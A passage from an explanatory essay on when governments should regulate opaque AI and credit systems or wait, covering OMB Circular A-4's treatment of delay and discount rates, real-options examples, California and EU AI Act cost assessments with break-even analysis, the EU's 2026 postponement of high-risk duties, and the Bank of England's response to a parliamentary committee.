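But governments often learn less from early use than Gans assumes. In his model, a year of full use is certain to reveal any harm, and the government then stops at once. Bad loans can take longer than a year to show up, and the Australian government kept Robodebt going through years of complaints. A government that allows early use to learn from it has to assign somebody to count the harm and give somebody else the power to stop the use.

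Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for later research. So the disagreement is mostly about facts, and the answer may differ between systems. For example, a study might reveal that the lender's network depends on refinancing, while using the network when interest rates are low would not.

### What American agencies have to count

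Governments rarely use such models when they write rules. They use a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates a proposed rule's costs and benefits. An agency explains why the rule is needed, describes what would happen without it, lists alternatives, and estimates the effects of each, in money where it can. It then looks for the alternative with the largest net benefit (benefits minus costs), which may not have the highest ratio of benefits to costs. A rule that costs $1 million and brings $5 million in benefits has a higher ratio than one that costs $10 million and brings $20 million, but the second leaves the public $6 million better off than the first.

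American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it twenty years later with *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The two versions treat waiting differently:

| | 2003 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off a rule | Agencies may treat it as an alternative when they lack data | Agencies may value a change in timing "in some situations" |
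| Main warning | Acting now gives up the value of waiting, though delay can also harm people | Delay may be especially costly when a rule prevents irreversible harm |
| Important effects without a price | Agencies should calculate how large they would have to be to change the result | Agencies may consider doing so |
| Default discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% |

In 2023, OMB said options analysis might help with, for example, exhaustible resources, endangered species, and rules whose effects depend on the timing of economic developments. It advised agencies that lacked data to consider collecting it as part of a rule. OMB's 2003 guidance is broader and recommends weighing the value of delay whenever waiting would reduce uncertainty and some of the costs are irreversible.

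The discount rate matters for opaque systems because their flaws may appear late. Preventing $100 million of harm 20 years from now is worth $67 million today at a 2% rate, $55 million at 3%, and $26 million at 7%. An agency that follows the 2003 text will therefore put a lower value on finding a slow-acting flaw than an agency that uses 2%.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. In his order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told OMB on January 31, 2025 to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one, which OMB did on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 and to all other final rules only since January 2025, so few agencies can have had much practice with it.

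### When the rule is the irreversible investment

*Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a comment by Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity on OMB's draft of the 2023 circular, argues that agencies should use options analysis for far more than endangered species. It points out that a new rule has the three features of Dixit and Pindyck's investments: it is hard to reverse, its effects are uncertain, and the agency can choose when to issue it. An agency should therefore compare regulating now with regulating later and with not regulating at all. OMB kept the draft passage almost unchanged in the final version.

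Suppose a rule would make lenders spend $100 million redesigning their credit models so they can explain refusals. The lenders can't get the money back if the government later repeals the rule. Over the next five years, the explanations will be worth either $60 million a year to borrowers or $5 million a year, with equal probability. Issuing the rule now brings an expected net benefit of $62.5 million. If the agency waits a year, finds out which value is correct, and issues the rule only if it is $60 million, the expected net benefit is $70 million.

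The agency should still act now if the explanations might be worth more than $75 million a year, because losing a year of them would then cost more than the information is worth. It should also act now if nobody plans to gather information in the meantime, because waiting a year would then reduce the expected net benefit to $30 million. Even when waiting is better overall, it benefits lenders at borrowers' expense, since lenders avoid the risk of a wasted investment while borrowers go without explanations for a year.

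The center quotes the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, who argues that when two easily repealed rules have the same expected benefit, the agency should choose the riskier one. For example, one rule might be sure to bring $10 million a year for ten years, while another is equally likely to gain $40 million a year or lose $20 million a year. Both average $10 million a year. But if the agency would repeal the risky rule after one bad year, that rule is worth $190 million on average over the ten years, compared with $100 million for the safe one. If the agency would never repeal it, both rules are worth $100 million on average.

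To show that rules are hard to reverse, the center cites an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that 67.4% of American regulations have never been updated. This is weak evidence, because some of those regulations may work well and need no change. Recent rules on AI and banking have been easier to change. OMB replaced its own circular after fifteen months, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on credit algorithms after two to three years, and the EU postponed much of its AI Act before the duties took effect. Repealing a rule is easier than recovering what a company has already spent to comply with it, so agencies would do better to ask how much of the compliance cost is sunk than how hard the rule is to reverse.

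An agency can also overlook the value of waiting when it grants permission. Livermore (2013) argued that the American government did this with offshore oil by treating each decision to drill as now or never. The oil would still be there in ten years, when the government would know more about prices, extraction costs and environmental damage. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that delay has value, but didn't require the government to quantify it. This reasoning supports delay less strongly for an AI system, because a system left unused for ten years will be obsolete.

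### Two assessments of AI rules

California and the European Union have both estimated the cost of rules on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency published its assessment in 2024, as part of a larger package that included cybersecurity audits. The European Commission published one with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

| | California's automated-decision rules | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
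|---|---|---|
| Costs in money | Notices, opt-outs and answers to requests, about $835 million in the first year | €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements for an average system, €3,000–7,500 to verify this, and €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight |
| Benefits in money | None for these rules | None for safety or rights |
| Benefits of explanation | Described in words | Described in words |
| Value of postponing the rules | Not estimated | Not estimated |

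California's agency estimated that the package as a whole would bring benefits of about $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66 billion in 2036. These benefits are the cybercrime losses that audits and better security would prevent. They don't measure the value of telling a person how a computer decided on their loan, job or apartment, although a reader who looked only at the totals could easily think they do.

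Businesses objected to the cost, and in 2025 the agency limited the rules to systems that replace or nearly replace human decision-making. It cut its estimate of the first-year cost to about $143 million. Companies that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A company can avoid the rules by giving the final say to a person who can interpret the system's output and has the authority to change the decision. This saves money, but an opaque score gives the reviewer little basis for judging the decision.

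The Commission estimated that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000, so meeting the requirements and verifying compliance would add 5–9%. It compared several ways of regulating, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI, but it didn't consider introducing the same rules later. After the 2021 proposal, lawmakers added a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, so the Commission's figures don't include the cost of providing one.

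### How large would the missing benefits have to be?

Neither assessment can show that the rules cost more than they are worth, because a benefit without a price counts as zero in the total. The costs are easier to estimate because companies know what they pay lawyers and programmers. Estimating the value of preventing mistakes requires knowing how many people a system wrongly refuses, how many of them an explanation would help, and how much a refusal harms them.

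An agency that doesn't know these numbers can do a break-even analysis, working backward from the cost as the company in the waiting rule did when it couldn't estimate the chance of a flaw. If a wrongful refusal costs a Californian $5,000 on average, the narrowed rules would cover their first-year cost by preventing or correcting 28,600 such refusals, about one for every 1,400 residents. The original rules would have needed to prevent or correct 167,000. The agency could look for evidence on whether 28,600 is realistic by asking lenders and employers how often they change a decision after a complaint.

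On the Commission's figures, the EU's duties for a high-risk system cost an organization between €34,000 and €54,500 over five years of use, mostly for human oversight. If a serious failure would do €1 million of harm, the duties have to lower the chance of one by 3.4 to 5.5 percentage points over that time to pay for themselves. If a failure would do €10 million of harm, about half a percentage point is enough. If the system could do only €30,000 of harm, the duties cost more than they save even if they prevent every failure.

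For systems that could do great harm, the compliance costs probably don't outweigh the benefits, if the duties work. The Dutch government's €6.9 billion bill for the childcare benefits scandal equals the cost of complying with the duties for about 127,000 systems at the higher estimate. This comparison favors the rules, because the scandal is an extreme case and the opaque model did not cause most of the damage.

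Whether the duties are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce the risk, which break-even analysis doesn't estimate. If a company meets a documentation requirement by filling in forms that no engineer reads, the reduction may be close to zero. Officials who favor a rule can also call almost any threshold plausible, though this would be harder if the agency published the threshold in advance and compared it with results a few years later. OMB's 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis whenever important effects have no price, so an American agency that left it out would be departing from that guidance.

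### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU has since delayed some of its AI rules while letting companies keep using the systems those rules cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start of the AI Act's duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

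The main reason was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that explain how to comply. This is a reasonable argument for giving companies the option to wait. A company complying without the standards might build its documentation and testing in 2026, then have to redo them in 2028 without recovering the cost of the first attempt.

Based on the Commission's older figures, a sixteen-month delay in human oversight duties would save an organization roughly €6,700 to €10,700 per system. For a serious failure that would cause €1 million of harm, these savings justify the delay if the duties would have lowered the chance of failure in that time by less than about 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. Most of the remaining compliance cost is only postponed.

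But the postponed duties include building systems that automatically log what they do. Those logs would help investigators learn how often high-risk systems fail and why. If Gans is right that people learn about harm mainly through use, the EU will have sixteen more months of use with fewer records to learn from. It could have kept the logging duty on schedule and postponed the duties that depend most on the missing standards.

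The postponement may also lead companies to delay preparing for the next deadline. Those that prepared for August 2026 took on compliance costs that their competitors could defer, and in 2027 they may wait to see whether the date moves again.

### Is the Bank of England waiting?

In early 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized financial regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this description on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Her letter lists what the Bank has done.

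The Bank issued principles for managing model risk in 2023 that cover AI and other models, and it made AI a topic for its supervisors to examine in 2026. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms every two years. The Bank also meets firms' risk officers and runs a consortium whose members study explainability, reliance on a few suppliers, and how AI might spread trouble through markets. It is also working with other countries to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they might all sell at once.

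Most of this is information gathering. In the economists' sense the Bank is therefore waiting, but in the way Fisher recommended, by putting resources into learning. The committee's complaint is stronger where the Bank or the government could already have acted. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden answered that the Bank was analyzing AI scenarios that would inform its broader tests. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would put the services they provide to financial firms under direct oversight. The regulators had published the rules for this in November 2024, but when Breeden wrote, the Treasury was still collecting evidence and had not designated anyone.

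The Bank argued for holding back because financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. But Breeden also expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms carried out their plans. She wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but did not say what level of use or loss would justify acting.

Such a level has to be below the most use the Bank is willing to allow without a rule, because rules take time to write. If firms' use of AI agents for payments doubles every year and a new rule takes two years to introduce, use will quadruple in that time, so the Bank would have to start work when use is a quarter of its limit. If it relied only on a survey every two years, it might find use at just under a quarter of the limit and not look again until use had almost reached the limit, with the rule still two years away.
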